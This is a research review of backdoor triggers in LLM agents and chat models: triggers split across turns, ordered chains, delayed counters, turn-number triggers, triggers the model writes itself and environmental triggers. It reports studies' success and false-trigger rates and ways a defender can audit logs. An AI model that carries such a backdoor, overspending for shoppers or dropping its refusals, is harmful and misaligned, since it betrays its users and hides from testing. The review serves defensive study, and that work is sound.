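# Backdoor triggers in AI agents that are split across steps, delayed, or set by the environment

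## What is a backdoored agent, and what counts as its trigger?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, acting through tools such as a web browser, a file system or a shop's search page. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in the model that appears only under a condition chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. The attacker usually plants the backdoor by tampering with the model's training data. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

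In the simplest backdoors, the trigger is one word in one message. Attackers have more options with agents, because agents read many messages and tool results during a task and sometimes carry notes into the next one. The trigger can be split into parts that arrive at different steps, take effect only after a delay, or be a fact about the agent's surroundings, such as the date.

### The agent loop and the backdoor inside it

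A user gives the agent an instruction. The model writes a thought, which is a short piece of reasoning, and chooses an action, such as a search. The program around the model carries out the action and returns an observation: a list of products, the contents of a file, a web page. The model then receives the instruction again with everything that has happened since, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the loop as

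$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

where $q$ is the instruction, $ta_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$, $o_i$ is the observation that follows, and $O$ is the environment that produces it. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ (the numbers fixed by training) gives to each possible next thought and action. The whole sequence for one task is a run. A session is a conversation or task that starts with a fresh context.

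Suppose a shopping agent is asked for walking boots. It searches, reads the results, compares them and buys a pair that fits the request. A backdoored version does the same unless a certain condition holds, in which case it picks the most expensive item on the page. The two versions use the same loop and the same program around the model, and differ only in $\theta$.

In the usual account, a backdoored model reaches its victim through the supply chain. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* that training a good specialised agent is expensive, so many users use a ready-made one. An attacker can publish a model that already contains the backdoor, or poison data that someone else will use for training.

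A backdoor differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an instruction into text that the agent reads while in use. Prompt injection can work on a model with clean weights. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, accordingly classify backdoors as attacks during training and prompt injection as an attack during use. The difference remains when the injected text acts late. *Hidden in Memory* studies documents that cause an assistant to store a false memory about its user, which can have no effect until a later conversation even though the model has no backdoor.

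### The trigger as a yes/no function

Let $c$ be everything the model receives at a given step: the instruction, the earlier thoughts, actions and observations, and any text the surrounding program adds. A trigger is a function $T(c)$ that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The shopping agent picks the most expensive item when $T(c) = 1$ and shops normally when $T(c) = 0$. Because $T$ depends only on $c$, a date cannot act as a trigger if nothing in $c$ states or implies it.

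In the simple case, $T(c) = 1$ whenever the instruction contains a particular word. The other cases change what the function looks at.

When a trigger has several parts, $T(c) = 1$ only if all its conditions hold: $T(c) = A_1(c) \wedge A_2(c) \wedge \dots \wedge A_k(c)$. The shopping agent might overspend only if the request mentions a gift and the search results include a discontinued item. Xu and Parhi describe an early version for plain language models, the Composite Backdoor Attack, which puts parts of the trigger in different components of one prompt and needs all of them. In an agent, the parts can arrive in successive observations, as in the chain-of-trigger attack of Qiu and colleagues (2025), and each may pass a filter that checks one message at a time.

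With a delayed trigger, the function depends on how many actions or sessions have passed. The agent might shop normally for nine purchases and overspend on the tenth, or overspend two sessions after a certain word first came up. With an environmental trigger, the function depends on a fact that nobody has to type to the agent, such as whether it is December or, in an example from Li and colleagues, whether a directory contains a specific file. The condition can also be a property of the input other than its words, such as its length in *MetaBackdoor* (2026).

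These cases overlap. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that must first be switched on and then acts after the agent has read three pieces of bad business news in three separate sessions, in any order. This trigger has several parts and a delay, and its later parts are facts about the environment.

The clean yes/no is a simplification, because a model learns the function from examples and may learn it only roughly. In one test in *MetaBackdoor*, the backdoor was supposed to leak the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) once the input reached a length of 64. It already did so 15% of the time at length 60, but only 75% of the time at 65, and it reached 100% at 67.

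A split trigger also differs from a split payload, which is harmful content delivered in pieces and joined later; the survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes an attack that breaks its backdoor into fragments to get past safety audits. A split trigger only determines when the model's behaviour switches, and that behaviour may be a single ordinary-looking action, such as buying the most expensive boots.

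### Triggers in the request and triggers in an observation

The first papers on agent backdoors, in 2024, sorted triggers by where they appear. Yang and colleagues separated triggers in the user's request from triggers in an observation that the environment returns. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) made nearly the same distinction, based on what the attacker can reach. In their "active" attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's input. Their "passive" attack is for an attacker who cannot give the agent input directly and instead hides the trigger in the agent's environment, for example on a web page the agent will visit.

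Yang and colleagues tested both positions on their own shopping agent. In the request version, a request for a certain kind of product made the agent search only one brand. In the observation version, the agent searched normally but bought that brand whenever it appeared in the results. With 50 poisoned examples in the training data, the request backdoor worked in 100% of test cases and the observation backdoor in 78%. They conclude that a trigger in an observation is harder for a model to learn. That seems plausible, but the two versions were tested on different sets of requests, which may explain part of the gap.

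They also pointed out that if the trigger is a common phrase or an ordinary shopping goal, any customer can set it off without knowing.

This division is now mostly of historical interest, because it classifies attacks by where the trigger sits and assumes that the whole trigger sits there. *AGENTQ* (2026) traces how later work moved on to attacks on the agent's reasoning, planning, memory and tool use. Researchers also began to use the word "backdoor" more loosely. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) use it for attacks that plant trigger text in a plan, a memory store or a tool result, and most of the attacks they compare leave the model's weights unchanged. Their results are better evidence of how planted text moves through an agent than of how a poisoned model behaves.

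### Where the earlier parts are kept

If one part of a trigger arrives at step 2 and another at step 9, the first part has to be stored somewhere in between. An ordinary deployed model can't store it in its weights, because they stay fixed once training ends (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). Any state from one call that the next call needs must therefore be included in the new prompt (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). That leaves four places where the first part could be kept between steps.

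The nearest place to hold the earlier part of a split trigger is the context window, the text that the model receives at each call. Within one run, the observation from step 2 is normally still there at step 9, so the model can read both parts together without saving notes. The observation stays there until the session ends or the surrounding program cuts or summarises old steps. Feng and colleagues give some idea of how well planted text survives from step to step. On a GPT-based agent, triggers persisted in about 44% of attacks on planning, 60% of attacks on tools and 78% of attacks on memory.

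Many agents save notes that the program running them loads at the start of the next session, so a backdoor can carry over between sessions. Dai and colleagues' backdoored models wrote the current stage of a hidden plan into memory. In each later session, that stage and other conditions, such as which tools were available, determined the next move. The researchers acknowledge that the attack needs both persistent storage and a program that automatically puts the stored text into each new prompt.

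The third place is the program code around the model. Feng and colleagues distinguish the context visible to the model from internal state, such as planning data and cached results. A step counter in that code can support a delayed trigger only if the code passes information about the count to the model, for example by including "purchase 10 of 12" in the prompt.

The outside world is the least obvious of the four. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, observe that people routinely feed a model's output back to it. For example, someone might ask an assistant for code on Monday and ask it to revise the same file on Thursday, in a new session with no stored memory. If the model has marked the file in a way it can later recover, the file carries the state. Salem and colleagues made this work through prompting and through fine-tuning, but they do not claim that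 today's models do it unprompted. They also note that the model cannot distinguish its latest output from an older copy, so it can reliably add to such a record but not erase from it.

A defender can check the four places by examining the transcript of the run, the changes to stored memory between sessions, the surrounding program and its logs, and the files or messages that the agent wrote and later read again. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls agent backdoors "largely a state-integrity problem" and puts control of persistent state among the main defences. Dai and colleagues also recommend audits that follow stored information across sessions, but they have not measured how well such audits work or what they cost. They warn that starting a new conversation does not isolate an agent that keeps its memory or shared files.

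An exception is a trigger that appears in full in a single observation, such as today's date. The agent doesn't have to remember earlier parts, so a search of its stored state may find nothing.

### Two rates: success and false triggering

Two numbers describe how closely a backdoor follows its trigger. The attack success rate is the share of cases with the complete trigger in which the hidden behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the share of cases with no trigger, or with only some of its parts, in which the behaviour appears anyway:

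$$\text{success rate} = \Pr(\text{hidden behaviour} \mid T = 1), \qquad \text{false trigger rate} = \Pr(\text{hidden behaviour} \mid T = 0)$$

Wang and colleagues' results show the standard pattern. The backdoors succeeded in 85% to 100% of cases with the trigger and in 0% without it, across three models, three kinds of task and two fine-tuning methods.

A success rate means little without the rate for a clean model on the same test. A shopping agent with no backdoor will sometimes buy the most expensive boots because they fit the request best. In the observation test of Yang and colleagues, the backdoored model scored 78%, while two models with no backdoor scored 9% and 7% because they sometimes chose the favoured brand anyway.

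The false trigger rate takes more work to measure when a trigger has more parts. A trigger with $k$ parts has $2^k - 1$ incomplete combinations, including the one with no parts present. A four-part trigger has 15, and a test on ordinary inputs may cover only one of them. Dai and colleagues measured false activation by leaving out the initial trigger. In their main experiment, the four models took some step of the hidden plan in 0% to 7.3% of those cases, on average over three runs, and attempted the final harmful step in 0% to 0.7%.

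A false trigger rate of zero in such tables can also be misleading. In another of their tests, no model misfired in 100 untriggered episodes, but a backdoor that misfires 3% of the time would still produce that result in about one test in twenty.

Papers can also use the same metric name for different quantities. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the malicious behaviour gets past their detector, and their false positive rate is the share of benign behaviour that the detector flags. The 4% success rate they report for one attack on a database agent therefore depends on the detector as well as the backdoor.

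## How can a trigger be spread over several turns or observations?

The shopping agent overspends when a user requests a gift and an item is discontinued, so one part of the trigger comes from the user and the other from the shop. The attacker has to choose a rule for combining the parts, and that choice affects how often the backdoor activates by accident and how easily a model can learn it.

### Rules for combining the parts

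The simplest rule, already given, is that every part must appear, in any order. The gift and the discontinued item can come in either order and any number of steps apart, as long as the model can read both when it chooses what to buy.

A stricter rule also requires the parts to appear in a fixed order. If $A_i(s) = 1$ means that part $i$ appears at step $s$, then $T(c) = 1$ only if there are steps $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_k$ with $A_i(s_i) = 1$ for every $i$. With three parts, only one of the six possible orders satisfies this rule.

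A threshold rule is looser. It requires any $k$ of $n$ parts, where $A_i(c) = 1$ if part $i$ appears anywhere in what the model reads:

$$T(c) = 1 \text{ if } A_1(c) + A_2(c) + \dots + A_n(c) \ge k$$

With a 2-of-3 trigger, the agent might overspend once it has encountered any two of a gift, a discontinued item and a request for express delivery. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe their attack as this kind of threshold trigger, an idea they borrow from a cryptographic method for sharing a secret. But every trigger they tested had two parts and needed both, so their experiments don't show whether a model can learn a trigger that needs only some of its parts.

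A trigger can also combine parts of different kinds. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) defines a backdoor that acts at chosen turn numbers in a conversation, and a joint version that also requires the content of the user's current message to meet a condition. In its review of earlier work, *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists triggers with several parts separately from triggers that build up over time, but a joint trigger seems to belong in both groups.

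### How often would an ordinary user set it off?

Take three conditions, each of which holds in 1% of sessions, and assume that they are independent. All three hold together in

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

of sessions, or one in a million. A service with a million sessions a day would see the complete trigger by accident about once a day. With only one of the conditions as the trigger, it would see 10,000 accidents a day, and somebody would soon complain.

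A trigger split into several parts can use ordinary words. A one-word trigger has to be a rare word so that users don't activate it by accident, but rare words look odd in a message. Three common words can form a rare combination without any of them looking odd.

If the three parts must appear in a fixed order and all six orders are equally likely, accidental activations fall to one session in six million. If any two of the three parts are enough, they rise to $3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3$, or about one session in 3,400.

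The one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the conditions being independent. Someone who mentions a passport is more likely than average to mention a hotel and a visa. If the second condition holds in 30% of the sessions that meet the first, and the third holds in 30% of the sessions that meet both, all three occur in about one session in 1,100. An attacker who wants few accidental activations would therefore choose trigger parts from unrelated subjects.

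A split trigger is also more likely to appear by accident in a longer session. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted words in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They counted by round, meaning a user's message and the reply. "Explain" occurred in 5.3% of rounds, "python" in 3.9% and "inflation" in 0.25%. If the words were independent, all three would occur in the same round about once in 190,000 rounds. But the parts of a split trigger can occur in different rounds. In a session of ten rounds, each word has ten chances to appear, and on the same assumption all three would occur in about one session in 300. Real conversations stay on a topic, so the true figure would differ. Anyone estimating the risk of accidental triggering needs rates per session, because rates per round can make a long conversation look far safer than it is.

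The rule described above is the one the attacker wanted the model to learn. The model may have learned a looser rule, in which case an incomplete trigger will sometimes activate the backdoor.

### The first split triggers, in chat models

Two groups built split triggers for chat models in 2024. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, used conversation topics as the parts of the trigger. Their backdoored model would answer a harmful question that it normally refused, but only if the user had raised another particular topic earlier in the conversation. Both topics were criminal in one version, while the other version used banking as the earlier topic, which few filters would block.

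They tested two small open models, TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B and Vicuna-7B, on 100 conversations for each version. When both topics were present, the backdoor succeeded in 76% to 94% of conversations, compared with 3% to 18% for models trained only on the clean part of the data. With one criminal topic alone, the backdoored models still refused 88% to 96% of the time, close to the clean models' 94% and 95%, so testing one harmful topic at a time would have revealed little wrong.

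The backdoor also survived further training. People who download a chat model often fine-tune it on their own examples of helpful and safe answers. After Hao and colleagues did this, the two-topic backdoor still worked in 65% to 72% of conversations. They also gave TinyLlama a backdoor triggered by a single criminal topic, and the same fine-tuning cut its success rate from 78% to 10%. They point out that ordinary safety data contains refusals on that topic, which directly counteract a single-topic backdoor. Presumably few of those examples contain both topics of the two-topic trigger. Fine-tuning on more examples weakened the two-topic backdoor further, but its success rate stayed above 50% even when the new training set was much larger than the poisoned one.

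In a side experiment, they put both topics into one message to a model that answers single instructions, and the backdoor worked about 80% of the time. So a model can learn a two-part condition without splitting it across turns. The split helps the attacker because each question can stay natural and unchanged. When Hao and colleagues joined the two questions, the result had a similarity of only 0.63 to the harmful question alone, on a measure where 1 means the same meaning.

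The second topic always came in the final turn, so these experiments did not test whether order matters. Tong and colleagues tested this with triggers whose parts were short pieces of text in the first two user turns. The hidden behaviour was a refusal to help with a harmless request. They tried rare tokens (letter strings that seldom occur in normal text), personal names, and strings that an automatic search had found to work well. No trigger had three parts; the phrase "results with 3 triggers" in their abstract refers to these three types of text.

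Mistral-7B gave the refusal in 79% to almost 100% of conversations with both parts, depending on the type of text and the amount of poisoned data. It did so in 0% to 11% of conversations with only one part. Llama 3 8B learned the rule much less precisely. It refused in 63% to almost 100% of conversations with both parts, but also in up to 60% of those with only one. In one setting, it refused in 36% of conversations with neither part.

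Misfires like these can outnumber accidental activations by the complete trigger. Suppose two names each appear in 1% of sessions, independently. Out of 10,000 sessions, about one would contain both names and 198 would contain exactly one. In the setting where Mistral misfired most, it refused 11% of the time on the first name alone and 0.8% on the second alone. At those rates, there would be about 12 refusals on an incomplete trigger for every one on a complete trigger.

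Tong and colleagues' measurements on Mistral only partly support their conclusion that the position of the trigger's parts does not matter. The ranges below cover three amounts of poisoned data.

| Type of part | Both parts, positions as in training | Order swapped | Second part one turn later | First part twice, second missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 96–99% | 70–85% | 65–68% | 19–74% |
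| Personal names | 85–98% | 86–98% | 51–60% | under 1% |
| Searched strings | 79–100% | 79–100% | 12–76% | 6–76% |

Swapping the parts made almost no difference for names and searched strings, and a moderate difference for rare tokens. Moving the second part from the second user turn to the third reduced success in all nine settings, in one of them from almost 100% to 12%. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model begins to forget earlier text. Another possibility is that the model had seen the complete trigger only in the first two turns and partly learned those positions. This drop came from a gap of one extra turn, and the parts of an agent's trigger may be many steps apart.

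The last column gives the results of a check in which the first part of the trigger was repeated and the second part was left out. With names, this almost never set off the backdoor, so the model had learned the specific pair. With the other two types, it often did, which suggests that the model had partly learned to react to any two strange strings. This is useful to a defender because a test might set off such a backdoor without containing the right trigger. The paper also proposes a defence, decayed contrastive decoding, which adjusts the model's word probabilities as it writes.

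The two groups disagree about how model size affects vulnerability. Hao and colleagues found that the 7B model learned the backdoor better than the 1.1B model, and they expect larger models to be more vulnerable. Tong and colleagues found that the 7B model learned better than the 8B one, and they suggest that smaller models pick up such shortcuts more easily. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the first uses only two models and the second uses models that are nearly the same size but come from different developers.

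### A chain of triggers in a shopping agent

In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from chat to an agent and required the triggers to appear in a fixed order. Their agent works in WebShop, a simulated online shop for testing agents. The backdoor is meant to make the agent buy the most expensive item. The attacker supplies the finished agent and so controls all of its training.

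The trigger has three parts. The first is in the user's request, and the other two are text that already exists on the shop's pages, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything there. When the agent reads the first part, it drops the user's goal and takes an action the attacker has chosen. The attacker has explored the shop in advance and knows this action leads to a page with the second part. The second part prompts another wrong action, which leads to the third.

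The agent takes the $k$-th wrong action only if the text it has just received contains part $k$ and it has already acted on every earlier part in the right order. If no part has appeared, the agent shops normally. If a part is missing or comes out of order, the agent takes what Qiu and colleagues call a rollback action, which stops the diversion and returns the agent to the user's task. The model learned this from training runs that included both complete and broken chains.

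The test set contained 393 runs. The researchers measured success at each step when the chain was intact, the false trigger rate when parts were missing, and the correction rate, which is the share of broken chains in which the agent took the rollback action. They also compared the agent's completion rate on ordinary shopping tasks with those of the original model and a version fine-tuned only on clean data.

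| Model | Attack success at steps 1, 2, 3 | Average success | Correction rate | Ordinary tasks: original / clean fine-tuning / backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.38 / 0.56 / 0.68 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.00 / 0.06 / 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.18 / 0.10 |

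The average false trigger rate was 0.00 for all four models. The highest single rate was 0.04, for AgentLM-7B when only the third part appeared. This study, unlike many, tested every incomplete combination of the three parts, so the results are good evidence that a small model can learn an ordered condition quite precisely.

A model can behave abnormally even when its false trigger rate is zero. When Llama 3.1 received the first and third parts of the trigger without the second, it never took the attacker's action, but it took the rollback action in only 57% of runs, so it must have done something else in the other 43%. A defender who looked only for the attacker's action would miss these runs, even though they may be a sign that something is wrong with the model.

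The agent starts to misbehave before all three parts of the trigger are present, although the word "chain" can suggest otherwise. The first wrong action needs only the first part; all three are needed only for the last step. In the main experiments, the first part was a rare token in the user's message, so a simple filter for odd strings might remove it before the chain could start.

Qiu and colleagues partly answer this objection in an appendix to the paper. They replaced the rare token with a word that customers might plausibly use, and changed the hidden aim to favouring one brand. On AgentLM-7B, the only model they tried it on, success was 1.00 at every step and the false trigger rate was 0.00. They comment that rare tokens give slightly sharper activation, but a version with a second rare token misfired more often, in 20% of runs that had the first two parts but not the third. The two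 versions also had different hidden aims, so the choice of word may not explain the difference.

When the first part of the trigger is an ordinary word, customers can start the chain by accident. The one-in-a-million arithmetic doesn't apply here because the parts are far from independent: the agent's reaction to each part leads it to the next. If 1% of customers happened to use the first word, close to 1% would start the chain, and most of them would probably end up with the attacker's product. The later parts do little to make activation rare, but they keep the agent on course over several steps and stop it if the shop looks different from what the attacker expected.

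The attack also works on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, but less cleanly than Qiu and colleagues claim. Their summary table gives a success rate of 1.00 at the third step, while their detailed table gives 0.75. The summary row is identical to the row for AgentLM-7B in the text experiments, which suggests a copying error. The detailed figure is therefore more credible, and it lowers the model's average from 1.00 to about 0.91. The model also took the rollback action in only 26% of runs in which the third part appeared alone, while the summary table gives a correction rate of 0.99.

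The paper's most surprising claim is that the backdoor makes agents better at their normal work. The backdoored agents did beat the original models, but clean fine-tuning is the fairer comparison, because any extra training on shopping tasks should help. The backdoored version beat the cleanly fine-tuned one only for AgentLM-7B and AgentEvol-7B, both of which had already been tuned for WebShop. The gain looks real for AgentLM-7B. Out of 200 ordinary tasks, its backdoored version completed 28 that the clean version failed, and failed 4 that the clean version completed. AgentEvol-7B gained only two percentage points on ordinary tasks, but much more (0.78 against 0.55) when the shop's first reply was blank. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 did worse with the backdoor than with clean fine-tuning in nearly every condition, and never better.

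The gains probably arose because the training runs with broken chains taught the agent to back out when a page was not what it expected. Qiu and colleagues give much the same explanation. They did not train a model on harmless examples of recovering from a wrong page, which would have shown whether the backdoor itself contributed to the gains. Someone choosing an agent therefore can't treat a good score on a standard benchmark as evidence that the agent has no backdoor.

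With the backdoor, Llama 3.1 completed only 3% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3 only 10% (last column of the table). Few people would use a shopping agent that fails at least nine times in ten, so the near-perfect attack results on these two models are better evidence of what a model can learn than of a threat to real shoppers.

Qiu and colleagues tested no defence and did not measure whether the attack survives changes in the shop. Their tests with blank or random pages measured only how well the agent completed the user's task. The later parts of the chain come from pages that the attacker explored in advance, so the frequent changes to a real shop's catalogue or search ranking could break it.

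### Parts that the model writes itself

In the attacks described so far, each part of the trigger reaches the model from outside, in a user's message or an observation. But the model's input at every step also includes its own earlier output, so a part of the trigger can be there instead.

Zhang and colleagues built a backdoor that activates when the model's previous answer contains a particular word. The model then answers a harmful question that it would otherwise refuse. The user's messages never contain the word. Across four open models, the backdoor succeeded in 84% to 100% of dialogues in which the word had appeared. When the word failed to appear, the models mostly still refused, but the false trigger rate reached 17% in one setting. After an ordinary first turn on an unrelated subject, they refused at least 96% of the time.

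The success rates count only dialogues in which the model had already written the word, which it did in 22% to 65% of cases in the main tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could raise this share to nearly 100%, and they reached 100% with five hand-picked questions, each asked 40 times. Some samples are also small. Judging from the reported percentages, Gemma-7B's perfect score at the lowest level of poisoning rests on about 25 dialogues. All the dialogues had two turns, so the word always appeared in the answer just before the harmful question. It is uncertain whether the attack would succeed over a longer gap, because one extra turn considerably weakened the backdoors of Tong and colleagues.

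The trigger can also appear in the model's own reasoning. In *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), it is something that comes up as the model works through a problem, such as an addition step in an arithmetic problem. The model then changes that step, or adds another at the end, and gives a wrong answer. The user's question need not contain the trigger, and the attacker cannot fully control when it will appear.

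*DarkMind* uses "backdoor" in the looser sense, because the hidden rule is in the written instructions of a customised chatbot. Someone inspecting those instructions could find it, whereas the rule that Zhang and colleagues' models learned exists only in the weights. Guo and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and o1, on five sets of arithmetic problems. Averaged over the models, the trigger activated in 90% to 92% of cases, depending on the problem set, and the attack success rate was 71% to 88%. They call the loss of accuracy negligible. That is fair for the stronger models, but one version of the attack cut Llama 3's accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 65% to 49%, which users might well notice.

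In both attacks, a log of user messages and tool results would not contain the deciding part of the trigger. Defenders also have to log the model's answers and, where available, its reasoning.

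## How can a backdoor wait for a later turn or session?

A backdoored shopping agent that overspends on its tenth purchase needs a count of its purchases. Its fixed weights can't store the count, so the count must be in the conversation, in program code in or around the model, or in notes that the agent saves for later sessions. Where the count is stored affects how long the backdoor can wait, whether a restart resets it, and what evidence a defender can find.

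### Counting the turns of a conversation

A chat model receives all the earlier turns each time it answers, so the conversation already contains a count. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* uses this count as the trigger. If $t$ is the current turn and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of turns that the attacker has chosen, the activation function is

$$g_{\mathcal{T}}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \in \mathcal{T} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

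This function does not take the user's words as input, so they do not affect when the backdoor activates. In the main experiments, $\mathcal{T}$ contained every turn from the ninth onwards. The model was meant to answer the first eight messages normally and to reply to every later one with the same irrelevant sentence.

A model can learn to recognise a particular turn, such as the ninth, even though the input doesn't state the turn number. Before a conversation reaches the model, the surrounding software puts it into a template with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. The model can learn to identify the turn from the pattern of these markers.

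The researchers tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. The fixed sentence appeared at 96.0% to 99.4% of target turns, with an average of 98.1%, and at only 0.04% of other turns. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 rated the models' answers at those other turns within about half a point of a clean model's answers. The joint version, which also requires a particular word in the current message, worked about as well.

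A model that seems to count turns might instead be reacting to the length of the input, as the models in *MetaBackdoor* did. To test this, the researchers gave the DeepSeek model conversations that had reached the ninth turn, with lengths of about 1,800, 3,000 and 3,900 tokens (words or pieces of words). The backdoor's success rate was 97% to 99% at all three lengths. In conversations with about 3,800 tokens but only eight turns, the backdoor wrongly activated 0.16% of the time. This is good evidence that the model responded to the turn number, although the researchers report the test for only one of the four models.

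Changes to the template give some idea of how the models count. When the researchers replaced the usual role labels with generic ones, the backdoor still worked in 86% to almost 100% of cases, so it did not depend on one label. Rewriting the whole conversation in an unfamiliar format cut the success rate to about 5%. Few operators would accept this change, because it also cut scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by almost half, even in clean models.

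The backdoor was less precise on two unfamiliar collections of dialogues, where its success rate averaged 91.7% and its false trigger rate rose to about 1% per turn. If misfires were independent, about 8% of conversations would contain an irrelevant sentence within the first eight turns, which would probably lead to complaints.

A trigger that requires both a gift and a discontinued item goes off in few sessions, but a turn-number trigger set for the ninth turn goes off for every user who gets that far. The turn-number trigger stays hidden only while testers and users stop earlier. The researchers argue that many testers will, because long conversations cost more to run and check.

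The hidden behaviour can also be less obvious than a fixed sentence. In another experiment, the models' answers from the ninth turn onwards were relevant but only one sentence long. GPT-4 rated these answers 1.9 to 3.3 points below those of clean models. A user might notice the decline and blame it on the length of the conversation.

All of these experiments used chat, not agents. In many agents, each tool result arrives as a separate message, so an agent might reach a chosen turn number within a single task. But agent programs often cut or summarise old steps, which changes the number of turns the model sees and could keep the count from reaching nine. No one has tested either possibility yet.

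The attacker in this study planted the turn-number backdoor by tampering with the code that computes the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The stored training data stayed clean, so checking it would not reveal the backdoor. The tampered code is evidence, but a user who downloads the finished model may never see it. Ordinary further training does not reliably remove the backdoor either. It left the success rate above 95% for three models and reduced it to 71% for Mistral.

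Once the model is in use, the best evidence is in the transcripts. A defender who sorts logged answers by turn number should see the same change at the same turn in unrelated conversations, a pattern that sorting by topic or user could easily hide.

### Text that the agent copies forward

An agent can also keep a trigger alive by repeating it. Feng and colleagues describe the process with a simple update rule:

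$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the text the model can see at step $t$, $p_t$ is the plan it writes, $m_t$ is what it retrieves from memory, and $o_t$ is the result of a tool call. If any of these contains the trigger, so does the input at the next step.

Suppose an attacker plants a trigger phrase once, on a product page that the shopping agent reads at step 2. The agent repeats the phrase in its plan at step 3 and saves it in a note at step 4. If the surrounding program then deletes the old product page, the trigger remains in the agent's own copies.

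It is less clear how often this happens. Feng and colleagues report persistence figures for a GPT-based agent of 44% for planning, 78% for memory and 60% for tools. But they also report the same figures as average attack success rates, and averaging the individual success rates for two GPT models on three tasks gives the same results. The figures therefore measure how often the attacks achieved their aim, not how many steps the planted text survived.

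The averages also hide a lot of variation. The planning figure comes from a single attack, BadChain, and none of the three figures includes the fourth task, using a web page. On that task, the six attacks succeeded against the one GPT model tested in only 0% to 9% of cases.

Feng and colleagues also argue that small disturbances grow when each action changes the agent's next situation. Their main evidence is a driving task, in which BadChain succeeded in 92% to 98% of cases on five open models. On coding and question answering, the rate for the same models was only 12% to 22%. The explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the closed models, where BadChain's success rate on driving ranged from 14% to 58% and overlapped with its rate on coding. The hidden behaviour also differed between tasks, from a sudden stop to deleting a database, and some behaviours may be easier to cause.

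Copying also helps the defender, because a complete log of the run shows every copy. A defender who finds a suspicious phrase in a late step can search backwards for its first appearance and learn how it entered. Attacks on memory also used more tokens as the trigger grew stronger, because the agent kept retrieving the planted text and putting it back into the prompt. An unexplained rise in token use might therefore be worth investigating, though Feng and colleagues did not test it as a way to detect attacks.

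They did test a signal designed for single answers, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the words it writes. Words that served the attack had slightly higher probabilities on average, but the difference varied between tasks.

### A counter in the program code

The turn count resets with each new conversation, so an attacker who wants to count across many users and sessions can add a counter to the software.

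In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a counter into the model itself. The counter goes up by one whenever an input contains a certain combination of trigger words. While the count is below a threshold, the added code suppresses the effect of those words, so the model answers normally. Once the count is above the threshold, the code responds to any input with the combination by raising the score of the attacker's chosen answer above all others.

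The model was BERT, an older language model that here sorts short texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. With the threshold set at 500 exposures, the results on four standard text-classification benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Success after activation | Success over the whole test, including the wait | Accuracy on normal inputs: clean / backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 99.2% | 95.6% | 96.3% / 95.5% |
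| SST-2 | 98.7% | 93.7% | 92.5% / 91.9% |
| OffensEval | 99.8% | 89.3% | 85.2% / 84.6% |
| Twitter | 100% | 99.0% | 95.1% / 94.2% |

The attack almost never succeeded before the 500th exposure, apart from a few early activations after the 400th. The success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The added code overrides the model's judgement, so high rates after activation are expected. They are evidence that the switch works, but provide little evidence about whether a language model could learn to count exposures in its weights.

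The paper's formula for the threshold also seems to contain a mistake. It gives the number of exposures needed as

$$O^* = \left\lceil (a/c)^{1/b} - 1 \right\rceil$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are settings chosen by the attacker. With the central values from the paper's sensitivity tests ($a = 250{,}000$, $b = 2$, $c = 500$), the answer is 22. The measured curves do change at about 500, so they are a better guide to the timing than the formula.

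Ding and colleagues argue that delay is useful to an attacker mainly because it allows everyday words to serve as triggers. Such a word can appear many times during testing while the model still behaves well. Their example is a financial chatbot that gives sensible advice about a certain share for months and then, after perhaps 10,000 questions, starts recommending it.

They did not build this chatbot, and their experiments used rare letter strings, not common words. They explain that the usual measures of success stop making sense when the trigger appears in a large share of ordinary inputs. The claim about everyday words is therefore still untested. Delay would also only postpone discovery, because once the backdoor became active, a common word would set it off for anyone who used it.

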